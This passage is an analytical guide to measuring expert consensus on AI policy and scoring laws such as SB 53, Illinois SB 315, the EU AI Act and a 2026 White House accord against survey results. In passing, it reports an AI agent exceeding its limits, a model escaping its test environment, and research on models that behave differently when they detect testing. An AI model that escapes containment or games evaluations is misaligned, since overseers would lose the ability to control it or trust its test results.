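The best-known negotiated reports come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC produces them. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from a range of disciplines and regions. The authors meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Where they can't, the report uses standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and can set out alternative interpretations. Governments then go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

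Unlike a percentage, a report written this way can explain why experts disagree, but it can also make them seem more cautious than they are. Critics of the IPCC say that seeking agreement leads authors to emphasise expected outcomes, for which they can agree on a number, over extreme ones. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so an AI report could have the same problem.

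The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus are both negotiated documents, but they have different purposes. For the safety report's 2025 edition, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The report's main task was to summarise the evidence and identify existing agreement. For instance, it found broad agreement that people should judge the danger of openly released models by how much they add to existing risks, although experts disagreed about how much they add.

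The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that came out of a meeting that May, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models. The organisers present it as a consensus on research and not as a policy document. They also note that agreement is possible because companies and countries give up little competitive advantage by sharing this kind of research. A legislature could therefore use it to decide which safety research to fund. It doesn't show that the contributors would support a licence or a pause, both of which would seriously disadvantage some of their employers.

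Bommasani argues that the AI field has ways to produce and summarise evidence but none to build consensus on policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, help build it, because the conference attracts researchers from across the field (more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024) and has a strong reputation outside it. He suggests three inexpensive trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after. His example topics include which tests of AI models policymakers should trust and what should determine which models a law covers. Experts disagree on the second topic. Some defend thresholds based on computing power, while others call them a poor measure of risk.

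One objection is that AI researchers are too divided for this to work. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others think it will be an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before years of effort brought them together. He adds that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better ways to measure AI systems, or on which evidence would settle a dispute.

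The climate comparison is limited because climate scientists were building agreement largely about a physical system, and the IPCC avoids prescribing policy. Bommasani likewise leaves out questions such as whether now is a good time to regulate AI. His reply is convincing for technical questions, but it doesn't address the most political ones. Even if the objection is right, the debate surveys would be worth running because they would show how divided the researchers are. NeurIPS would also have to manage its dependence on funding from AI companies. Bommasani thinks it can do this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for peer review.

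### Testing for agreement

An average can't show whether experts agree. Suppose two groups of 100 experts rate the statement "The law should require a licence to train a frontier model", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Clustered group | Split group |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (1) | 5 | 40 |
| Disagree (2) | 15 | 10 |
| Neither (3) | 60 | 0 |
| Agree (4) | 15 | 10 |
| Strongly agree (5) | 5 | 40 |
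| **Mean** | 3 | 3 |
| **Median** | 3 | 3 |
| **Interquartile range** | 0 | 4 |
| **Share who agree (4 or 5)** | 20% | 50% |
| **Share within one point of the median** | 90% | 20% |

The median doesn't distinguish the groups either. In the split group, the 50th answer from the bottom is a 2 and the 51st is a 4, so the median is 3, which nobody chose. The interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up, does differ between the groups. The same thing happened in the European study, where cooperation on technical standards and a new international scientific body for AI both had a median importance of 4 out of 5. Their interquartile ranges were 1.5 and 3, so opinion was much more divided about the scientific body.

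The clustered group would pass the test that Saeri and colleagues used, because 90 percent of its answers are within one point of the median. But most of its members neither agree nor disagree, and only 20 percent support the licence. A narrow spread shows only that the experts gave similar answers, so to claim that they support a law, an analyst also needs a threshold for the share who agree.

The interquartile range ignores the top and bottom quarters of the answers, so it can miss a minority that strongly disagrees. If 80 experts answer 4 and 20 answer 1, the interquartile range is zero and 80 percent agree. If all 20 opponents are lawyers who expect a court to strike the law down, a legislator needs to know that. The full distribution will reveal such a minority, and breaking the answers down by profession may explain it.

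A simple index can help when there are many items to check. Let *m* be the mean and *s*² the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. On a five-point scale, calculate

*P* = *s*² / ((5 − *m*)(*m* − 1)).

The denominator is the largest variance possible with that mean. *P* is 0 if everyone gives the same answer (except 1 or 5, which make the denominator zero) and 1 if the answers are all split between 1 and 5. It is 0.18 for the clustered group and 0.85 for the split one. Equal numbers at every point would give 0.5. The index doesn't show how large each side is, because 90 people at one end and ten at the other would also score 1, so the analyst has to read it alongside the share who agree.

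When support is close to the threshold for agreement, chance can determine whether a sample meets it. If 35 of 50 randomly chosen experts support a law, the share is 70 percent, but support in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 83 percent. An analyst who set a two-thirds threshold should report that the sample met it but the whole group may not.

### What climate science and rapid surveys can teach

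Studies of the climate consensus show that the measured level of agreement depends on which experts or papers are counted. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), Cook and colleagues read almost 12,000 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of global warming, and 97 percent of the rest attributed it to humans. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Doran and Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists. Of all respondents, 82 percent thought human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures, compared with 75 of the 77 (97 percent) who specialised in climate and actively published on it.

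The climate result is strong partly because two different methods produced it. AI researchers could count papers too, for example on whether computing power predicts how dangerous a model is. Counting papers would work badly for policy judgements, because someone who writes a paper about licensing probably has a stronger opinion on it than most of the field. Papers that take no position would also be harder to interpret. A climate paper may omit the cause of warming because its readers take it for granted, but that can't explain why an AI paper doesn't mention a licensing law.

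*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (2024), by the philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues, describes a survey of scientists that takes about ten seconds to complete. Participants respond to one statement on a five-point scale. Coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed colleagues at their own institution, and 6,807 of the 20,085 scientists they invited responded. The response rate was 34 percent, compared with 15 percent in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers.

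The test statement was that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. A question about a licensing law would be harder to fit into ten seconds, because a fair one has to describe the duty, the penalty and the cost. Many of the scientists in such a network would also know little about AI. The method would suit a narrower proposition that an earlier, longer survey has tested. An analyst could repeat the question at little cost to see whether opinion has changed.

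### How quickly results age

The survey of national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues was already out of date on one question when it appeared in September 2026. They had asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight percent of respondents said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. Within about three weeks of the survey's close in mid-July, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had all published accounts of security incidents, and WIRED had reported that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment. Respondents might answer differently after reading about these events.

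Slow publication makes this worse. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its December 2024 survey of AI researchers. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) was drafted by language models and checked by researchers. In early 2026, the most recent large survey it could use was from October 2023. In that survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before. Negotiated reports can take even longer. The IPCC has completed six assessments in 37 years.

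A new model can overturn a forecast in a day, while a view on how much delay is worth accepting for greater safety may last for years. An analyst using an old survey should list what has happened since it closed and consider which answers those events could have changed. Substituting a newer survey is risky if its question was different. In the spring of 2026 the median security practitioner expected AGI-like systems in 2032, while LEAP's median expert, assuming AGI arrives this century, put it in 2050. Events can't explain the 18-year difference, because the surveys overlapped. LEAP's very demanding definition required a commercial system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

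Repeated waves avoid this problem, but they take a lot of expert time. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, so if all 339 took about that long, one wave would take roughly 250 hours. Repeated waves also let the analyst detect smaller changes. If the same 100 people answer twice, the 14-point margin of chance between two separate samples of 100 is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their first and second answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to about 6 points.

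The added precision of another survey wave is worth the expense when support is close to the threshold for agreement, a legislature still has a decision to make, and events could plausibly change experts' minds. If 95 percent of experts support incident reporting and have no obvious reason to reconsider, another wave would add little.

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They recommend choosing in advance which developments should prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks. An analyst could likewise ask a policy panel a few important questions again after a serious incident. Opinions given in the first week may partly reflect shock, so it would be sensible to repeat the questions a few months later, before telling a legislature that expert opinion has changed.

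## Scoring a law against expert opinion

Once a survey has shown what experts want, the analyst scores the law on the same scale. This mostly takes careful reading. It goes wrong when the analyst decides what counts as a match after seeing the law's text, or combines the scores with a formula that favours one kind of law.

The analyst first lists the survey's measures in the exact words the experts saw, then writes a coding rubric, the rules for turning a law's text into scores, before anyone reads the law. Two people then score the law independently and note the provision behind each score. They calculate how well they agree, settle their differences, and then compare the scores with the experts' answers. They should not see those answers earlier, because someone who knows that 98 percent of experts want audits may be more inclined to find an audit requirement in the text.

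### Writing the rubric

A simple rubric has three levels, plus a label for missing evidence. The examples apply it to one statement from the GovAI survey, that companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before deploying them.

| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No provision asks for the practice | A law that only makes companies disclose whether they had an audit |
| 0.5 | The text asks for the practice without requiring it, or requires only part of it | A voluntary pledge; a compulsory audit of something other than the model |
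| 1 | A binding duty covers the core of the practice, and an authority can punish a breach | A compulsory outside audit of each model before release, with fines |
| Not scorable | The coder cannot find the text that would settle the question | A law that refers to unpublished guidance |

The "core" of each practice needs a definition too. The GovAI statement on incidents is that companies should report accidents and near misses to both state bodies and other developers. If the core includes all of that, hardly any law would score 1, but if it includes only reporting serious accidents to a government, most recent laws would. Either definition is defensible, but the analyst has to choose one before reading the law.

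### Two existing rubrics

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 on ten principles from the AI Life Cycle Core Principles framework. The rubric has four levels, and SB 53 does not reach the top one on any principle. It gets 2 ("partial") for security, transparency and cooperation, and 0 ("absent") for data stewardship and explainability. The other five principles, including safety and accountability, get 1 ("vague"). The analysis gives the main reason for each rating, such as, for accountability, that the law does not require independent audits.

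These ratings measure how far the law is from the framework's principles, which experts may not share. The two zeros are for principles on the origin and quality of training data and on explaining how models work. Schuett and colleagues covered neither subject in their 50 statements. When they asked respondents which practices were missing, only one suggested openness about training data, and only one suggested mandatory interpretability standards. Experts might well support both principles if asked. But leaving them out would raise SB 53's average rating from 1.1 to about 1.4, so the choice of standard affects the result.

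*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger rubric. It has 25 criteria in five categories and covers a country's whole portfolio of AI policy, including laws, strategies, budgets and official guidance. Coders score each part of a criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers drew the criteria from AI safety research, existing governance frameworks and the policies of eight jurisdictions, so this rubric isn't based on a survey of experts either. They have not yet scored a complete portfolio.

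By default, each category gets a fifth of the total weight, which its criteria share equally. Economic growth therefore counts as much as safety standards, at 4 percent each. Privacy counts for 5 percent because its category has fewer criteria. Prabhakar and colleagues describe equal weighting as a transparent baseline and do not claim that every criterion matters equally. Analysts may use other weights if they declare them in advance and also report the default result.

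Several of their rules would improve any comparison with expert opinion. Coders fix the list of documents and a cutoff date before scoring, so nobody can add a helpful document after a weak result. They give the lowest score only if a proper search finds nothing, and mark an item not scorable if the evidence is missing. They also score legal force separately from content. On legal force, the EU's AI Act would get 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get 2, even though the guidance may describe good practice more clearly than a vague statute.

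### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders who choose scores at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders score ten measures in each of four laws, with these invented results:

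| | Coder 2 gives 0 | Coder 2 gives 0.5 | Coder 2 gives 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1 gives 0** | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| **Coder 1 gives 0.5** | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| **Coder 1 gives 1** | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 items, so *p*ₒ is 0.75. Chance agreement, calculated from the totals, is (14 × 14 + 16 × 14 + 10 × 12) / 40² = 0.34. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.62.

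This version of kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 0.5 as just as serious as one between 0 and 1. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less. With linear weights, which count a one-step disagreement as half as bad as a two-step one, the result here is 0.71. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend weighted kappa for this reason, and want coders to choose the weights in advance and calculate agreement before discussing any scores. Agreement calculated after the coders have discussed their scores no longer shows whether the rubric works.

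The table is more useful than the single number for improving the rubric. Six of the ten disagreements are between scores of 0.5 and 1, so these coders probably need a clearer rule for when a duty covers the core of a practice.

Kappa can also be very low when the coders rarely disagree. Suppose each coder scores 19 of 20 provisions as 1 and the other as 0, but they choose different provisions for the 0. They agree on 90 percent of the provisions, yet kappa is slightly below zero because two people who almost always score 1 would agree about that often by chance. The analyst should publish the full table with kappa so readers can recognise such cases.

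### Two indices that rank the laws differently

The analyst may want to summarise the comparison in one number. Suppose a survey has recorded expert support for five policy measures, and the coders have scored two laws. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Share of experts in favour | Law A | Law B | Distance for A | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
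| Incident reports | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Licences | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A one-year pause | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

One possible index is support-weighted coverage. The analyst multiplies each score by the share of experts in favour, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the shares. With *s* for the share in favour and *x* for the law's score, this is

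coverage = Σ*sx* / Σ*s*.

Law A gets (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.375) / 3.48 = 0.65, and Law B gets 1.00.

Another index, which can be called closeness, is one minus the average distance between support and score:

closeness = 1 − (Σ|*s* − *x*|) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of measures. The distances for Law A add up to 1.22 and those for Law B to 1.52, so closeness is 0.76 for A and 0.70 for B. Law B wins on coverage and Law A on closeness.

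The two measures rank the laws in opposite order because of the pause. Coverage adds 0.30 to Law B's score for including it, although 70 percent of experts oppose it. Closeness gives Law B a penalty of 0.70 for including it and Law A a penalty of only 0.30 for leaving it out. Law B is 0.10 closer to the experts than Law A on licences, but this doesn't offset the 0.40 difference on the pause.

A stricter law always gets higher coverage, because raising any score increases the top of the fraction and nothing is subtracted. Even adding a measure that one expert in a hundred supports would raise the result. If Law C is Law B without the pause, it contains exactly the measures that most experts favour, yet its coverage is lower than Law B's, at 0.91. A strict law will have high coverage almost regardless of what experts think, so high coverage is little evidence that the law matches their opinion.

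Closeness at least penalises unpopular measures, and Law C gets the best result of the three at 0.78. But closeness compares two different things, the share of experts who want a measure and the law's score for how strict the measure is. For licences, which 55 percent of experts favour, the best result goes to a score of 0.5, which means a voluntary or partial licensing scheme. Possibly no expert wants that, because the 55 percent may all want compulsory licences and the other 45 percent may want none.

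The same confusion affects measures with wide expert support. If 98 percent of experts think companies should assess risks, but most of them would leave this to a voluntary code, a binding law still scores better on closeness.

### Comparing the law with the preferred level

The analyst asks each expert which level of regulation they prefer, where 0 is no measure, 0.5 is a voluntary or partial measure, and 1 is a binding duty. The analyst then subtracts the experts' median from the law's score on the same scale. The result is negative when the law is weaker than the median expert wants and positive when it is stricter.

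The table applies this to two invented groups of experts. In both, the share who want at least some version of each measure is the same as in the earlier example. The groups differ only in how much they want.

| Measure | Median in the milder group | Gap for A | Gap for B | Median in the stricter group | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
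| Incident reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Audits | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Licences | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A one-year pause | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

For the milder group, Law A is almost right and Law B is too strict on three measures. For the stricter group, Law A is too weak on audits and licences, and Law B is wrong only on the pause. We could not have distinguished these two situations from the support figures alone.

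The analyst should report the gap for each measure separately. A law that is one level too strict on pauses and one level too weak on audits would have an average gap of zero, the same as a law that matches expert opinion on both. If readers insist on a ranking, the analyst can count how many measures match, how many are too weak and how many are too strict.

A median doesn't show how divided experts are, so each gap should be reported with the share of experts who want something stricter and the share who want something weaker. Suppose that 45 percent of the milder group want no licences, 35 percent want a partial scheme and 20 percent want a compulsory one. Then 55 percent would want something stricter than Law A, which has no licences, and 80 percent would want something weaker than Law B, which makes them compulsory. Law B is therefore further from this group's wishes, even though both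 laws are half a point from the median.

### Four real instruments

The rubric can be tried on SB 53, Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the White House accord of September 2026. The standard is four statements from the GovAI survey, listed here with their average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2: companies should assess risks before deployment (1.9), commission outside model audits before deployment (1.8), report safety incidents (1.7), and publish their strategies for keeping their systems safe (1.5).

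The scoring below is only an illustration. The GovAI experts judged company practice, so a score of 1 does not mean they want the law. Schuett and colleagues also suspect their abstract wording raised agreement. They did not say when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of today and others of the period just before AGI.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can comply, is voluntary. Scorers therefore have to decide in advance how much credit to give a practice that appears only in the Code, and here it scores 0.5.

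**Risk assessment before deployment.** SB 53 requires developers to "post a report on their website before making available a new frontier model" and to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The Illinois law requires a safety framework that covers "catastrophic-risk assessment", and a report before each new or substantially modified model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The EU Act has what Prabhakar and colleagues call "additional duties for models that present systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk. All three laws score 1.

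The accord scores 0.5 because it is voluntary. Each signatory promises to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

A stricter coder could give the two state laws lower scores. CSIS reports that American bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The GovAI statement refers to "risks from powerful models" in general, so an assessment limited to catastrophes arguably covers only some of them.

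None of the four scores 1 on **outside audits before deployment**, although 98 percent of the GovAI experts agreed with this practice. SB 53 gets 0 because CSIS describes its final text as "only asking developers to disclose whether they used such a measure". The EU Act does not require outside evaluations either, but its Code asks companies to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, so the EU gets 0.5.

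*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 as going further than California and New York. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "an annual compliance audit". The auditor checks whether the company follows the law, which is different from testing a model before release. SB 315 therefore scores 0.5.

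The accord also scores 0.5. It commits companies to outside assessments of whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method.

These two American audits look more like another practice on the GovAI list, outside audits of a company's governance, which got an average rating of only 1.3. A politician who cited the 98 percent in support of either would be citing support for a different kind of audit. If governance audits were the standard, SB 315 would arguably score 1.

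**Incident reports.** Mayer Brown lists a duty to "report critical safety incidents" among SB 53's main requirements. Illinois requires developers to report such incidents to its emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The EU Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. All three laws score 1 if the core of the practice is telling a government about serious accidents, and 0.5 if it includes telling other developers. The accord scores 0 because its four commitments do not mention telling the government. Its companies promise to fix problems and report them to a committee of their own board.

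The California and Illinois laws both score 1 for requiring a published safety strategy. SB 53 requires a large developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website a frontier AI framework", according to the California Legislature's summary. Illinois requires developers to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" theirs, according to LegiScan. The EU scores 0.5 because CSIS found this practice in the Code, and the accord scores 0.

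California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. This exception probably shouldn't reduce the score, since the GovAI statements on publishing risk assessments and outside reviews allow similar ones. But the statement on safety strategies has no such exception, so two coders could reasonably disagree.

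| Practice | SB 53 | SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Outside model audits before deployment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incident reports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Published safety strategy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.88** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

The averages depend heavily on which practices are chosen. CSIS found published safety frameworks and risk assessments in all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary schemes it compared, so any list that includes these two will make most laws look good. Adding another GovAI statement, that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.6), would probably lower both state averages. CSIS reports that the newer state bills contain no duty to shut down a model. If neither law requires a pause, SB 53's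 average falls to 0.60 and SB 315's to 0.70.

The statement on pausing also shows why the analyst needs each group's preferred level. Employees of AGI companies gave it an average of 1.36, and everyone else gave it 1.91. The difference was not statistically significant in such a small survey, but if it is real, a law could match what company employees want but fall short of what others want.

### Counting enforcement

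In the scores above, a duty counts as enforceable even if it has not taken effect. A reader who wants to know what the law requires on a given date could count only the duties that an authority can enforce on that date and score everything else 0.

| Rule | SB 53 | SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rubric | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Enforceable on 1 December 2026 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
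| Enforceable by the end of January 2028, if nothing changes | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |

Illinois goes from first place to a tie for last, because its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audits start a year later. The EU loses the credit for its voluntary Code. The accord loses all of its credit, although its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in future. If Congress codified them, the analyst would have to score the new law as a separate version.

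Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The audit duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Some companies might prefer paying the fine to complying. The rubric still gives the duty full credit for legal force because an authority can punish a breach.

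A score of 0.5 can also hide differences in legal force. Illinois's SB 315 and the accord both got 0.5 for audits because each covers only part of the practice, although the audit is compulsory under SB 315 and voluntary under the accord. Scoring content and legal force separately, as Prabhakar and colleagues do, avoids this. If both audits get 0.5 for content, and legal force counts as 1 when binding and 0.5 when voluntary, multiplying the two scores gives 0.5 for SB 315 and 0.25 for the accord. The 0.5 for voluntary force is arbitrary, so the analyst should publish both scores as well as their product.

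### Counting the companies a law covers

An excellent duty that applies to two companies may achieve less than a modest one that applies to twenty. Scorers can account for this by multiplying each provision's score by the share of relevant companies it covers.

In the GovAI survey, Schuett and colleagues named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the kind of company they meant, which suggests that these are the relevant companies for scoring the accord. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it, as did Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord therefore covers four of the five companies, which lowers its average score from 0.25 to 0.20.

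A law's provisions can cover different companies. According to LegiScan's summary, SB 315 applies incident reporting to all frontier developers but the safety framework only to large ones. Suppose that eight of 20 frontier developers are large (invented numbers) and that the audits also apply only to those eight. The scores become 0.4 for risk assessment, 0.2 for audits, 1 for incident reports and 0.4 for publication, and the average drops from 0.88 to 0.50.

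That probably exaggerates the problem, because a start-up then counts as much as OpenAI. If the analyst instead weighted companies by the computing power they use, and the eight large ones used 95 percent of it, the average would be 0.84. But small companies can still be dangerous. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that future models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation might then be needed. The EU would lose less than the American states under either method because, according to CSIS, its thresholds are lower and it can designate smaller models individually.

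### A finer scale for audits

Three levels are too few for a measure such as audits, on which the texts differ so much. An analyst could instead use a scale with more steps and ask each expert which step the law should reach.

| Step | What a developer faces | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | A legal duty to disclose whether it used outside evaluators | SB 53 |
| 2 | A voluntary commitment to outside assessment | White House accord; EU Code of Practice |
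| 3 | A legal duty to have a yearly compliance audit | SB 315, from 2028 |
| 4 | A legal duty to have each powerful model audited before release | None of the four |
| 5 | The same duty, plus government approval of the result | None of the four |

If the median expert chose step 4, SB 315 would be one step short and SB 53 three steps short. The steps differ in size, so SB 53 would not necessarily be three times as far from the median expert's choice as SB 315. For a company, moving from step 4 to step 5 could be a much bigger change than moving from step 0 to step 1.

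Even the order of the steps is debatable. The ladder puts a promise to have an outside assessment above a duty to disclose whether one took place. An expert who doubts that companies keep their promises might reverse the two, since California can punish a company that breaks its disclosure duty. A few experts could rank the steps in a pilot survey before the analyst fixes the scale. If they can't agree on where a voluntary promise belongs, the analyst should put it on a separate scale for legal force.

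## Testing whether expert advice shaped the law

A law can closely match expert opinion even if lawmakers never consulted an expert. Experts sometimes endorse measures that are already planned or in use. The GovAI survey, for example, took many of its statements from company practice. Companies may also want the same rules as experts. Anthropic wrote to California's legislators that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", according to an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

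To show influence, an analyst has to estimate what the law would have contained if the experts had said nothing. Nobody can observe that, but three tests give indirect evidence:

- Compare successive drafts of the law with the dates and wording of the advice.
- Look at decisions where experts and companies wanted different things, and see who got their way.
- Across many decisions, use a regression to estimate how strongly adoption depends on each group's preferences.

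### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California suits the first test because its legislators wrote two bills on the same subject, one before an expert report and one after. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut down a dangerous model, and hire outside auditors. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have paid a penalty of up to 10 percent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

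Among prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI also opposed it. After Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

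Newsom's veto of SB 1047 cannot show whether he followed experts or companies, because he could have cited famous researchers whichever way he decided. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, and asked for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. The first objection cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and puts its heavier duties on companies with high revenue.

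Newsom then asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to lead a working group on frontier models. Li was one of SB 1047's best-known academic opponents, although Bengio was among the reviewers of the group's draft. The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill.

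*Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) shows that on 8 July SB 53 was still mainly about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Later that month the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the report's findings on transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. By 5 September legislators had narrowed the bill again, which the Assembly committee attributes to "opposition concerns". The Senate had passed the early version 37–0. It accepted the final one 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

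The table compares the report's main recommendations with the September text.

| Recommendation | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Entered, for large developers | Leading companies already did this, and SB 1047 would have required it |
| Publish the results of testing before release | Entered, for large developers | Companies already published such reports |
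| Require developers to report incidents and let users report them too | Entered, but some categories now cover only actual harm | New York's bill also required incident reports; business groups wanted lighter duties |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers as well as broken laws | Entered for certain employees; contractors removed | SB 1047 already protected whistleblowers |
| Make thresholds easy to update | Weakened: a state department advises the legislature, and the attorney general lost the power to change definitions | Legislators may have wanted to keep the decision |
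| Avoid general thresholds based on company size | Not followed: the heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue | A wish to spare start-ups |
| Have third parties assess risks | Weakened to disclosure; audits from 2030 dropped | Business opposition; few qualified auditors |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | Absent | Legislators may have left it for another bill |
| Publish more about training data and how people use models | Absent | Another state law covers training data, and SB 53 concerns catastrophes |

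The timing suggests that the experts influenced the law, since the transparency rules entered the bill within weeks of the final report. But a match between the report and the law is strong evidence only if it would have been unlikely without the advice. Let *a* be the probability that a provision appears in the law if the experts influenced it, and *b* the probability if they did not. Finding the provision multiplies the odds of influence by *a*/*b*. For a requirement to publish safety practices, *a* might be 0.95 and *b* 0.80, which would raise a 50 percent probability of influence to only 54 percent. For a provision pairing compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, 0.7 and 0.2 might be more realistic, which would raise the same 50 percent to 78 percent. These invented numbers illustrate why an analyst should look for unusual provisions.

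New York's RAISE Act is a rough comparison, because the legislature passed it in June 2025, too early for the final report to have had much effect. According to the California Assembly committee, SB 53 has two features that the working group recommended and the New York bill lacked: reports on each released model and an internal channel for employees' concerns. This difference is better evidence of the report's influence than SB 53's resemblance to the report alone, although New York legislators could have read the draft, which had been public since March.

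Quotations are weaker evidence of influence, because an official may cite advice to make a decision easier to defend. The committee's analysis quotes the report at length, but people who disagreed about the bill also cited it. Anthropic did so in support, and business groups did so when asking for changes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

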